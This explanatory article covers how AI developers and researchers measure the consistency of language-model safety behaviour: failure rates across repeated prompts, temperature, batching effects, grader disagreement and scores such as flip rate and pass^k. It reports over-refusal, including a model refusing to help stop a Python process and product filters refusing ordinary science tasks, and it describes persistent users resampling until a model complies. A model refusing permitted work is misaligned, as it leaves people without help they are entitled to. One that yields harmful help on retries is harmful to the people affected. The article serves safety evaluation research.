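# Measuring how consistently language models behave safely, across repeated prompts and levels of difficulty

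## How the safety of a language model is tested

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a prompt, the message a user types. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and to take special care with others, such as messages from people in distress. A safety test gives a model prompts like these and counts how often its answers break the rules. Testers have to count because the same model, given the same prompt twice, may answer differently.

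Suppose a tester asks a model one risky question 100 times, each time in a new conversation, and the model refuses 97 times and gives harmful help 3 times. A tester who asked only once would very probably have seen a refusal and recorded the model as safe, but about one such tester in 33 would have recorded it as unsafe. The 3% failure rate describes the model better than either verdict. Whether the model is safe also depends on how accurately 100 tries estimate the true rate, how many people will ask, how often each of them will try again, how hard the question was to handle well, and what failure rate somebody had decided to tolerate before the test began.

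### Why the same prompt draws different answers

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities based on the longer text. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred draws.

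The first few sampled tokens often matter most for safety. After a risky question, a model may give a high probability to tokens that begin a refusal and a low probability to tokens that begin a helpful reply. It will then usually refuse, but it will occasionally sample the start of a helpful reply. Because each new token depends on the text so far, that start makes the model more likely to continue complying.

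Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. The higher the temperature, the more often the model chooses unlikely tokens. At zero it always chooses the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always gets the same answer. However, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found different answers to identical prompts at temperature zero, and suspected that small rounding differences in the graphics chips that run the models were the cause. A temperature of zero also does not make an answer safe. If the most likely opening leads to a harmful reply, the model will give that reply nearly every time.

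### The steps of a test

Most safety tests follow the same steps. *AILuminate* (2025) presents a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons in which one piece of software runs the whole process. The software sends prompts from a database to the system under test, collects the answers, and passes each answer with its prompt to an automatic grader. The grader marks the answers that violate the benchmark's policy, and the software stores those marks and compiles a report from them.

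Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested its model Claude Fable 5.1 with prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The company also tested longer conversations, for which policy experts described a user's persona, aims and tactics, and a second model wrote that user's messages. Each conversation received a single label. One set, on covert influence campaigns, had 16 scenarios with ten different conversations for each.

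The tester then holds constant the model version, the temperature, any system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), and whether the model reasons before it answers. The result applies to those settings and may not hold under others. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

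The number of answers collected for each prompt affects the invented case above more than any other choice. Larsen describes one answer per prompt as standard practice in safety benchmarks. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, puts the usual number at one to three, often at temperature zero. This is reasonable, because every answer costs money and a temperature of zero makes results easier for others to reproduce. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used temperature zero for that reason when comparing 21 models. But such a test would almost certainly miss a harmful answer that appears three times in a hundred.

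To see such answers, testers collect repeats, which are answers to the same prompt, each given in a new conversation so that no answer can influence the next. This takes some care with a finished chat product. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put each of 30 questions to five chatbots 100 times. They ran every try in a separate browser session and switched off memory features wherever they could.

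A grader, either a person or another language model with written instructions, then labels each answer. Larsen's graders chose between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas used refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, where safe compliance includes replies that engage with a hostile question and correct its premise. Graders make mistakes and disagree, but even with perfect grading, the result can depend heavily on the grading rule. Anthropic deliberately used a strict rule, and its graders flagged answers that refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, including many that actively discouraged drug use.

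Broadwater measured how much the definition of failure matters by applying three definitions to the same 9,000 answers from each of two models, 100 for each of 90 prompts. When only harmful answers counted as failures, Google's small Gemma 3N failed 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%, a ratio of about four to one. Also counting answers to prompts that the model should have refused raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%, a ratio of about eleven to one. Counting incoherent text as well raised GPT-OSS-20B's rate to 7.8% and left Gemma's unchanged, which reduced the ratio to 2.5 to one.

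### Three figures from one set of answers

The last step is to summarize the labels as a single number, which can be done in several ways. Here is an invented test of five prompts with four repeats each.

| Prompt | Repeat 1 | Repeat 2 | Repeat 3 | Repeat 4 | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | safe | safe | safe | 0% |
| B | safe | safe | safe | safe | 0% |
| C | safe | safe | failure | safe | 25% |
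| D | safe | safe | safe | failure | 25% |
| E | safe | failure | failure | safe | 50% |

The right-hand column estimates the per-prompt failure rate, which is the probability that a given system fails on a given prompt. Four repeats give only a rough estimate, but they suggest that the system fails most often on prompt E. The average failure rate, which is the mean of the five rates, is 20%. The system failed at least once on three of the five prompts, so the share of prompts with any failure is 60%. A developer could truthfully report 20% or 60% from the same 20 answers, and a critic could point to the 50% on prompt E.

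The average failure rate and the share of prompts that ever failed can change independently. If all four failures had been on prompt E, the average would still be 20%, but only one prompt in five would ever have failed. With more repeats, the average settles towards a fixed value, while the share can rise but never fall, because a prompt that has failed once always counts as failed. In Broadwater's results, fewer prompts had a clean record under heavy repetition than with three answers each, for all four models. The share therefore means little without the number of tries. Its fuller name, failure within k attempts, includes that number, which is four in the grid.

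Each column shows what a tester would have found with only one answer per prompt. The failure rate would have been zero for repeat 1, 40% for repeat 3, and 20% for each of the other two.

### Asking once and asking again

Which figure matters depends partly on the user. An ordinary user asks a question once and acts on the reply, so their risk is the per-prompt failure rate for that question, which is 3% in the opening case. For a mixture of questions, the risk is the average failure rate, as long as people ask all of them about equally often.

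A persistent user can try again after each refusal and needs the model to fail only once. Someone who asked the opening question 100 times could expect about three harmful answers and would lose little but time on the 97 refusals. For such a user, the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful answer within a given number of tries is the better measure of risk. People without bad intent may also repeat a request, and Broadwater points out that software agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, may resend one on their own.

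Larsen estimated how many times a persistent user would need to repeat a harmful prompt before a model fully complied. The study put 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models, 20 times each, at several temperatures. Among the 454 pairings of prompt and model that produced at least one fully compliant answer, the median expected number of tries before the first such answer was two, and 69% of the pairings yielded one within five tries. A pairing that produces such an answer only once in 200 tries would usually have produced none in 20 and been left out, so the median for all pairings that can produce one may well be higher than two.

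### The model and the product

Most people use a language model through a product, in which the developer adds further safeguards to the model. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers: refusals the model learned in training, classifiers (separate programs that screen for unsafe content) across the system, and later detection of misuse. Programmers can instead use a model through an API, which lets their own software send prompts and receive answers, often without some of those layers. A company that uses an API to build a homework helper or a game character has to add any missing safeguards itself.

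Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 through the API with no system prompt, and again with the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's chat product. On average, 94.67% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmless without the prompt and 99.53% were harmless with it. The prompt therefore cut the failure rate by about nine-tenths, from 5.33% to 0.47%. It also reversed the model's ranking against Claude Opus 5, which did better than Fable 5.1 without the prompt (96.34% harmless) but worse with it (98.54%). Neither configuration included the live filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in production, so even the claude.ai results don't quite measure what customers encounter.

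Cantor and colleagues tested five public chatbots as they stood, through both the API and the user interface (the ordinary chat page). On the questions about suicide that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the chatbots answered directly 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time through the user interface. But over all 30 questions, Google's Gemini answered directly slightly more often through its user interface (76.7%) than through the API (71.0%). Results from the API therefore can't replace tests of the product itself.

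### Refusing too much

Testers also count over-refusal, which is declining a request that the model should have answered, because a model that refused every request would have a failure rate of zero but be useless. Al Hasan and Biswas give the example of a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. An older Llama model refused on the grounds that it could not help harm a living being, "including a Python process". Other refusals are more harmful. Cantor and colleagues note that a chatbot that declines to engage with a question about suicide may leave the person without any pointer to help.

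Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two errors in 21 models whose parameters anyone can download, which suggests that a tester can't measure one error and infer the other. With so few models, they could have missed a moderate correlation in either direction. The four individual cases below are more persuasive. They come from OR-Bench, a benchmark whose harmless prompts look risky on the surface.

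| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Llama and DeepSeek seem to show a trade-off between caution and usefulness, with one more cautious but less useful than the other. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, did badly on both measures, and Qwen did well on both. These models are small and mostly old, but the table is enough to show that a high refusal rate should not be taken as evidence of safety.

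Developers now tend to report both unsafe responses and refusals of harmless requests. Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless test prompts through the API and 0.34% of them with the claude.ai instructions, so the large fall in failures with those instructions came with a small rise in over-refusal. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones.

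Product filters can make the second error much larger than tests of the model alone suggest. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published in the newsletter *The Batch* in June 2026, described outside tests of Claude Fable 5, whose filters redirected requests that looked related to biology or cybersecurity to a different model. Evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in one test, and that the flagged requests included ordinary science questions. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that accepted the substitute model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failed task.

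## Why a weakness appears as a percentage of answers

The reason that safety tests produce percentages can be set out as a short argument:

1. A prompt fixes how probable each possible answer is. It doesn't fix the answer.
2. Safety training makes harmful answers less probable, but seldom brings their probability to zero.
3. Each answer that a user receives is one random draw.
4. A weakness is therefore a rate, and one answer can't reveal it.

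Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) state the opening premise mathematically in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. For a fixed prompt, a model defines a probability for every text it could produce, which is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens. Adding up the probabilities of all the answers that break a rule would give the exact failure rate for that prompt. The possible texts outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can do that sum, and testers have to sample answers and count the failures.

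The premise about training needs more defence. If training always either reduced a prompt's failure rate to exactly zero or left it at 100%, one answer would show whether the model fails on that prompt.

### Why training seldom reaches zero

One common method of safety training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a separate model learns from their choices to give each answer a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original version. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a tilt of the original probabilities towards high-reward answers. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives the best possible outcome of such training, which for a whole answer comes to:

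new probability = old probability × e^(reward / β) ÷ Z

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The factor e^(reward / β) can be tiny, but it is never zero for a finite reward, so an answer that was possible before training stays possible afterwards.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time before training, refusals earn 5 points more reward than compliance, and β is 1. Training divides the odds of compliance by e^5, or about 148, so the model still complies about 1% of the time. With a difference of 10 points, it would comply about 0.007% of the time. Real training only approximates this formula, and the reward may be wrong for unusual requests, so actual rates can be well above or below these figures.

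Under the formula, this kind of training can't make an answer possible if the original model had no chance of giving it. But language models turn scores into probabilities in a way that leaves every token some chance, however small.

### The arithmetic of one token

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. It also reports that making refusal openings more likely in a model without safety training brought its safety close to that of a trained one. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way.

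So take the simplest case, in which a single token decides between refusing and complying. The model computes a score for each option, called a logit. With two options, the chance of compliance is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(gap / temperature))

The gap is the logit for refusal minus the logit for compliance. This table gives the chance of compliance for three gaps.

| Leading option | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
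|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, by 4 logits | 1.8% | 0.33% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Refusal, by 1 logit | 26.9% | 19.3% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Compliance, by 1 logit | 73.1% | 80.7% | 88.1% | 100% |

When refusal leads by 4, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts failures from about one in 56 to about one in 3,000. When refusal leads by only 1, the same change cuts failures by a little more than half. When compliance leads, lowering the temperature makes failures more common.

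In practice, many different tokens can open a refusal, and the software may discard unlikely tokens before it draws. A setting called top-p keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a chosen share of the probability. With top-p at 0.99 and a temperature of 1, the compliance token in the top row would survive, because refusal covers only 98.2% of the probability. If the gap were 5 logits, compliance would have a 0.67% chance and the software would drop it, which is one way its chance at that step can become exactly zero.

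Later tokens also affect the failure rate. *Leak@k* (2025), a study of models trained to forget particular information, gives an example in which drawing one unlikely sensitive token made the following sensitive tokens much more probable. But a model can also switch from complying to refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm inside a model become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, and uses them to stop the answer partway. If half of the 1.8% of answers that open with compliance turned into refusals, and 0.5% of the answers that open with a refusal turned into harmful help, the failure rate would be about 1.4%.

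A model that reasons before it answers may sample hundreds of tokens before the deciding one, so the gap differs from one repeat to the next. If the reasoning leads to a gap of 6 logits nine times in ten and to a tie the tenth time, the failure rate at temperature 1 is about 5.2%, nearly all of it from the ties. Putting the average gap of 5.4 into the formula would give only 0.45%. *ShallowDefend* deliberately moves the decision later by having the model assess a request before it commits to a response. The effect of its training was spread over the assessment and peaked around the token that states the decision.

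### Whether a temperature of zero solves the problem

If random sampling causes occasional failures, setting the temperature to zero seems like a natural fix. Each prompt would then have one answer, safe or unsafe, and no failure rate to estimate.

This works only for prompts where refusal leads, as the last column of the table shows. Most sets of prompts also contain some where compliance leads, so the average failure rate over the set is still a percentage. Rewording a question also creates a new prompt with a new gap, so a user may get a different answer even if the model always answers each prompt the same way.

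A test at temperature zero is also a poor guide to how a product behaves at a higher temperature. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which studies models that reproduce their training text, notes that products normally use random sampling and that temperature zero reduces a probability to a yes or a no. Scholten and colleagues compared the two approaches on harmful requests, drawing 1,024 answers to a single request from each of three small models. The average answer was more toxic than the temperature-zero answer in every case. The models are old, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about current ones. The table predicts a difference in this direction for any prompt where refusal is the most likely response, and in the opposite direction where compliance is.

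Some developers don't let customers change the temperature. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* states that customers must set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset, and that they can't switch off the model's reasoning. Its page for the earlier Claude Fable 5 gives the same rule for temperature.

Scholten and colleagues found that lower temperatures reduced leaks of information a model was supposed to have forgotten, but also made its other answers less varied. They instead trained a model to be nearly certain of its answers only on the forgotten topics, and had the software switch to temperature zero whenever the model's confidence was high. This reduced leaks with little loss of variety elsewhere, but it depends on the confident answer being safe.

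Even at temperature zero, 4.9% to 12% of the prompts in Larsen's tests, depending on the model, received different labels across five repeats, though the grader caused some of those changes.

### How server traffic changes an answer

The rounding that Larsen suspected is part of the cause. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, includes a test that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

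Thinking Machines Lab showed that the same multiplication, run 1,000 times on a graphics chip, gave exactly the same result each time. The order must therefore change between two identical requests mainly for some reason other than the common explanation, which is that the chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence.

The company traced the variation to batching. A server processes requests from many users in batches, whose size varies with traffic. To stay fast, the software divides up its additions differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how many other people are using the server. No content passes between users, but the logits shift very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, the shift can swap them, and the rest of the text then diverges.

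Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size (batch-invariant computation), and all 1,000 responses were identical.

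Batch-invariant software is slower. A job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the best batch-invariant version, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% after the group built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang also lets users fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws, so they can repeat an answer exactly even above temperature zero. This helps a tester reproduce a failure but doesn't lower the failure rate, because another seed can still produce a different answer.

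The Feynman texts agreed for the first 102 tokens, and a refusal usually begins much sooner, so batching should change few refusals, mostly on prompts where the model is close to a tie. Kadadekar (2026) tested this in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The study gave three very small models the same prompts at temperature zero while varying the batch size and other serving conditions. It paired safety prompts with ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions to check whether batching affected safety in particular or disturbed all answers.

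Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. The others were errors by the automatic grader, which had, for instance, treated a reworded refusal as a different decision. Correcting for these errors lowered the safety rate to about 0.16%, close to the capability rate. The correction relies on one person's judgment, but the uncorrected rate was clearly too high.

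The difference between safety and capability also disappeared in a larger comparison of 15 models, where safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Answers changed from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance 81 times. Rates of change ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The type of safety training didn't predict which models were fragile, but the share of answers whose text changed at all had a correlation of 0.91 with fragility. A tester could therefore screen a model by comparing raw texts before paying anyone to grade them.

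Kadadekar also varied which requests were batched together and found no overall effect. But the experiment could only have detected a shift of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and 28 of the 31 changes it recorded were towards unsafe answers.

The clearest evidence about the cause comes from retesting 55 cases whose labels had changed in the original test. With standard software, 22 of them changed again. With batch-invariant computation, none did, and the texts were identical. Kadadekar chose these cases because they were unstable, so 22 in 55 is not an estimate of how often batching changes answers in general. But the drop to zero shows that batch-dependent rounding caused these changes. The study did not test whether the rates are similar in large models or above temperature zero.

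### Two models with the same average

An average failure rate of 1% can describe two different models. Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts. Model A fails on each prompt 1% of the time. Model B always fails on ten prompts and never on the other 990. If the tester runs each prompt once, both models should fail about ten times.

Running the test again shows the difference between the two models. Model A will again fail about ten times, perhaps seven or thirteen, but almost always on different prompts, while Model B will fail on the same ten prompts as before.

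To fail less often, Model A needs either a wider gap between refusal and compliance on every prompt or a way to reduce the effect of random sampling. In the one-token case, halving its temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut its failure rate from 1% to about 0.01%. Voting, which Larsen recommends for high-stakes decisions, would also help. If the software drew three independent answers and followed the majority, the majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. Filtering particular topics would do little, because the model fails equally often on every topic.

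For Model B, a lower temperature changes nothing, and three votes would produce the same harmful answer three times. Its developer has to find out what the ten prompts have in common, which might be a language, a subject or a style of phrasing, and then train the model on more examples of that kind or block such prompts with a filter. A test set might not include any of these prompts, and Model B would then get a perfect score. The tester could reduce that risk by using more varied prompts, but not by repeating the same ones more often.

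The two models also expose different people to harm. Model A fails users at random, while Model B fails only those who ask the ten questions. If those questions are all in one language, the average greatly understates the risk to its speakers. Real systems tend to show a mix of both patterns. In Larsen's tests, most prompts got stable answers, and those that didn't were concentrated in certain kinds of request, especially those involving copyright.

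### Whether one failure is enough

If a tester collects 1,000 answers and finds one that is harmful, that answer may be evidence of a real weakness, even though the rate is only 0.1%. The other 999 answers still matter because they help show how often the weakness appears.

A single genuine failure shows that the failure rate is above zero, so a claim that the model never gives such help is false. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves, within a simplified mathematical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, with a probability that rises with the prompt's length. A failure rate of 0.1% on a plainly worded question therefore puts no limit on the rate that a hostile user might reach with another wording.

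But the mere possibility of a failure is a poor standard for judging models. Nearly every text has some probability, so nearly every model would have nearly every weakness by that standard, and a developer who cut a failure rate from 10% to 0.001% would have achieved nothing. Wolf's theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and finding it may be very hard. Recorded failures may not be genuine either, since Kadadekar's reviewer checked 63 changes and found that 46 were not genuine.

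Which view is right depends largely on whether the first failure causes most of the harm. It does when an answer contains something people can keep and pass on, such as a password, private data or workable instructions for a weapon. Scholten and colleagues note that a leak in a small fraction of answers can then be as serious as a widespread one. Later refusals don't undo the leak, and leaking the same password again adds little harm. In these cases, one confirmed failure is enough reason to act, and the failure rate mostly indicates how soon the next person will get the same information.

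Most other failures, such as wrong advice about a medicine, a missing crisis referral or a needless refusal, harm one person at a time. Halving the failure rate roughly halves the number of people harmed, so the rate matters much more than whether a failure can happen at all. This is true even when the harm is permanent. A missing crisis referral could contribute to a death, which is a reason to demand a very low rate, but unlike a leaked password, it doesn't enable other people to cause the same harm.

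## What consistency means and how it is scored

A model is consistent on a prompt when its responses to all repeats of that prompt receive the same label. A model that complies with a harmful request 100 times out of 100 is therefore as consistent as one that refuses every time, so testers need to report a failure rate alongside consistency.

The two invented models have the same average failure rate of 1%. Model B is perfectly consistent because it always fails on the same ten prompts, while Model A fails at random and, with enough repeats, would give mixed answers to all 1,000. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines a consistency score that divides the variation among repeats by the largest variation possible at a system's level of accuracy. On a score of that kind, Model A would get zero and Model B would get the maximum score.

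Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked open models each multiple-choice exam question ten times and counted a question as consistent if at least nine answers matched. At a temperature of 0.3, Mixtral 8x7B answered 99% of the questions consistently but was consistently wrong on 29%, and repeating those questions would rarely have exposed the errors.

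### Repeats, rewordings and settings

Consistency over repeats means agreement between a model's responses when the prompt and settings stay the same. Consistency over rewordings means agreement when the same request is worded differently. Consistency over settings means agreement when the same prompt is run with a different temperature, system prompt or server load. A model can do well on one and badly on another, for instance by refusing every repeat of a prompt but complying with a rewording.

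*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) measured consistency over repeats of one prompt and over rewordings separately. Models chose between a fixed number of tokens in a game and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and the paper estimated the fixed amount that each model valued as much as the gamble. Over repeats, that amount had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Over rewordings, leaving out the most extreme fifth of values, it ranged across about 0.9 tokens for Opus 5 and almost nothing for the other three. The drawback of this steadiness was that many of the newest models simply picked the option with the higher expected value, and GPT-5.6 Sol largely ignored legal and moral constraints in the scenarios. These were also choices about risk, so they are weak evidence of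 how steadily the same models refuse.

Changes of setting can greatly affect how often a model refuses. *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, reports that refusal rates varied by 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models when the framing in the system prompt changed, and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the others. A tester could have called some of the other models either cautious or permissive, depending on the framing. However, *RefusalBench* describes Anthropic's models as being at a ceiling, and a refusal rate close to its maximum has little room to vary.

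### Larsen's 70,080 answers

Larsen's study, first published in December 2025 and later revised, repeated each prompt and varied one setting, temperature. It used 876 harmful prompts and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

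To score each prompt, Larsen defined the Safety Stability Index:

index = largest label count ÷ number of answers

One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so its index was 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A prompt whose answers all have the same label scores 1, even if that label is full compliance. Larsen called a prompt unstable if its index was below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose answers did not all have the same label.

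| Model | Average index | Flip rate | Unstable prompts | Answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |

Gemma was the most stable model and refused the least, while Qwen 3 refused the most and had the highest flip rate. Larsen suggested that there might be a trade-off between stability and caution. Four models are too few to establish this, and Llama doesn't fit the pattern well, since it refused about as rarely as Gemma but flipped almost as often as Qwen 3.

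With five answers per prompt at each temperature, the average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at 1.0. Rounding on the graphics chips explains some of the flips at zero. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics and passages from books, while prompts with plainly dangerous words tended to be slightly steadier than average. The overall flip rate is therefore a poor guide to any one kind of harm, and may well overstate how often these models flip on the most obviously dangerous requests.

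Larsen also measured how often a short test of Llama gave the same verdict as a long one, this time with a larger Llama model as the grader. A single answer matched the majority of the 20 answers 92.5% of the time. The majority of three answers matched it 95.1% of the time, and the majority of ten matched it 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed, a single answer matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

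The single-answer figures are equivalent to the stability index averaged over all prompts. If 15 of a prompt's 20 answers are refusals, its index is 0.75, and an answer picked at random matches the majority 75% of the time. This match rate is slightly inflated because the single answer is itself counted when determining the majority.

### How much of the flipping comes from the model

Some of the measured inconsistency comes from the grader. Claude and the larger Llama model gave the same label to 89.1% of 35,005 answers from Llama and Qwen 2.5. But both graders labelled most answers as refusals, so they would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the graders reached, was 0.62. Agreement was much lower on full compliance, the label that matters most. The Llama grader gave that label to only 1,417 of the 2,915 answers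 that Claude labelled as full compliance.

Claude, the grader, was also inconsistent. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 produced five identical texts for each of 154 prompts, and Claude gave mixed labels to nine of those sets, so those nine flips came from the grader. Qwen 2.5 had 81 flips in total at that temperature. If Claude's labels varied as often on the remaining prompts, the grader alone would account for about 51 of them. This suggests that most of Qwen 2.5's flips at temperature zero came from inconsistent grading, but the extrapolation is rough, and the same check on Llama found mixed labels for only one of 643 identical sets.

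Even a consistent grader can give very different results under different instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions with a single grading model. The measured harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

The number of labels also affects the flip rate. Larsen uses three, so a change from refusal to partial help counts as a flip, although some benchmarks would call both answers safe. Treating partial help as compliance reduced the average flip rate from 24.9% to 17.8%, and treating it as refusal reduced it to 11.4%. The lowest figure is closest to what most people would mean by a model reversing its response to a harmful request.

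Larsen acknowledges that the 0.8 cut-off for an unstable prompt is somewhat arbitrary. With a cut-off of 0.7, the share of unstable prompts would range from 4.3% to 8.6% across the four models, and with 0.9 it would range from 9.1% to 18.9%. Gemma ranks best at every cut-off tested, but the order of the two Qwen models changes.

A bigger limitation is that Larsen tested no large models. Pinhanez and colleagues found that larger models answered multiple-choice exam questions much more consistently. At a temperature of 0.3, three general-purpose models of about 8 billion parameters answered 53% to 79% of the questions consistently, compared with 96% to 99% for three models of 50 to 80 billion. Answering exam questions differs from refusing requests, but the gap is a good reason not to apply Larsen's flip rates to the models that most people use.

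### Why more repeats find more flips

Suppose that a prompt has a failure rate of p and the grader uses two labels, safe and failure. All n repeats fail with probability p^n, and all n are safe with probability (1 − p)^n. Every other outcome is a flip, so:

chance of a flip = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate of the prompt | 3 repeats | 5 repeats | 20 repeats | 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
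| 1% | 3% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 48% | 67% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The model behaves the same way across each row, and only the number of repeats changes. With enough repeats, the chance of a flip approaches 100% for any prompt whose failure rate is not exactly 0% or 100%. A flip rate is therefore nearly meaningless without the number of repeats, and flip rates from studies that used different numbers of repeats can't be compared directly.

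The number of answers affects flip rates even within Larsen's study. The flip rates at a single temperature are based on five answers and the overall rate of 24.9% is based on 20, which explains part of the gap between them. The same effect complicates one of Larsen's checks on the graders. Keeping only the answers on which both graders agreed lowered the flip rate for Llama and Qwen 2.5 from 26.8% to 17.5%, but discarding answers tends to lower a flip rate anyway, because it leaves fewer chances for answers to differ.

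Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failure in three repeats. The other 18.3% is not comparable to Gemma's nearly identical flip rate in Larsen's table, because it comes from three repeats instead of 20 and includes prompts that failed every time, which would not count as flips.

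The stability index depends less on the number of repeats, though small samples still make the answers to a prompt look more stable than they are. With two labels and a 50% failure rate, the index averages 0.69 over five answers and 0.59 over 20, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of answers grows.

Researchers can compare flip rates from studies with different numbers of repeats if they publish how many of each prompt's answers were failures. Suppose one of a prompt's 20 answers was a failure. Five answers drawn at random from the 20 would include it 25% of the time, so the prompt's expected flip rate for five repeats is 0.25. Averaging these values over all the prompts gives the study's expected flip rate for five repeats. The comparison is fair only if both studies used similar prompts, labels and settings.

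### Requiring every repeat to pass

Larsen's advice to collect at least three answers per prompt is reasonable for finding the majority label, but it doesn't help much with rare failures. If a model answers a prompt unsafely 5% of the time, three answers will all be safe 86% of the time. A majority vote can easily miss even a 20% failure rate. At that rate, the majority of five answers will be safe 94% of the time, although all five will be safe only 33% of the time.

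A stricter score, written pass^k, counts only the cases in which every attempt succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents, which have to follow company rules for every customer and not just for most of them. They defined it as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a tester runs a task n times and sees c successes, the estimate for that task is:

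C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. With 19 safe answers out of 20 and k set to 5, the estimate of pass^k is 75%. When success means a safe answer, pass^k is 100% minus the chance of at least one unsafe answer in k attempts.

The older and confusingly similar pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming problems, where software can test each attempt and keep one that works. It measures safety poorly, because a safe fifth answer doesn't undo the harm from four unsafe ones.

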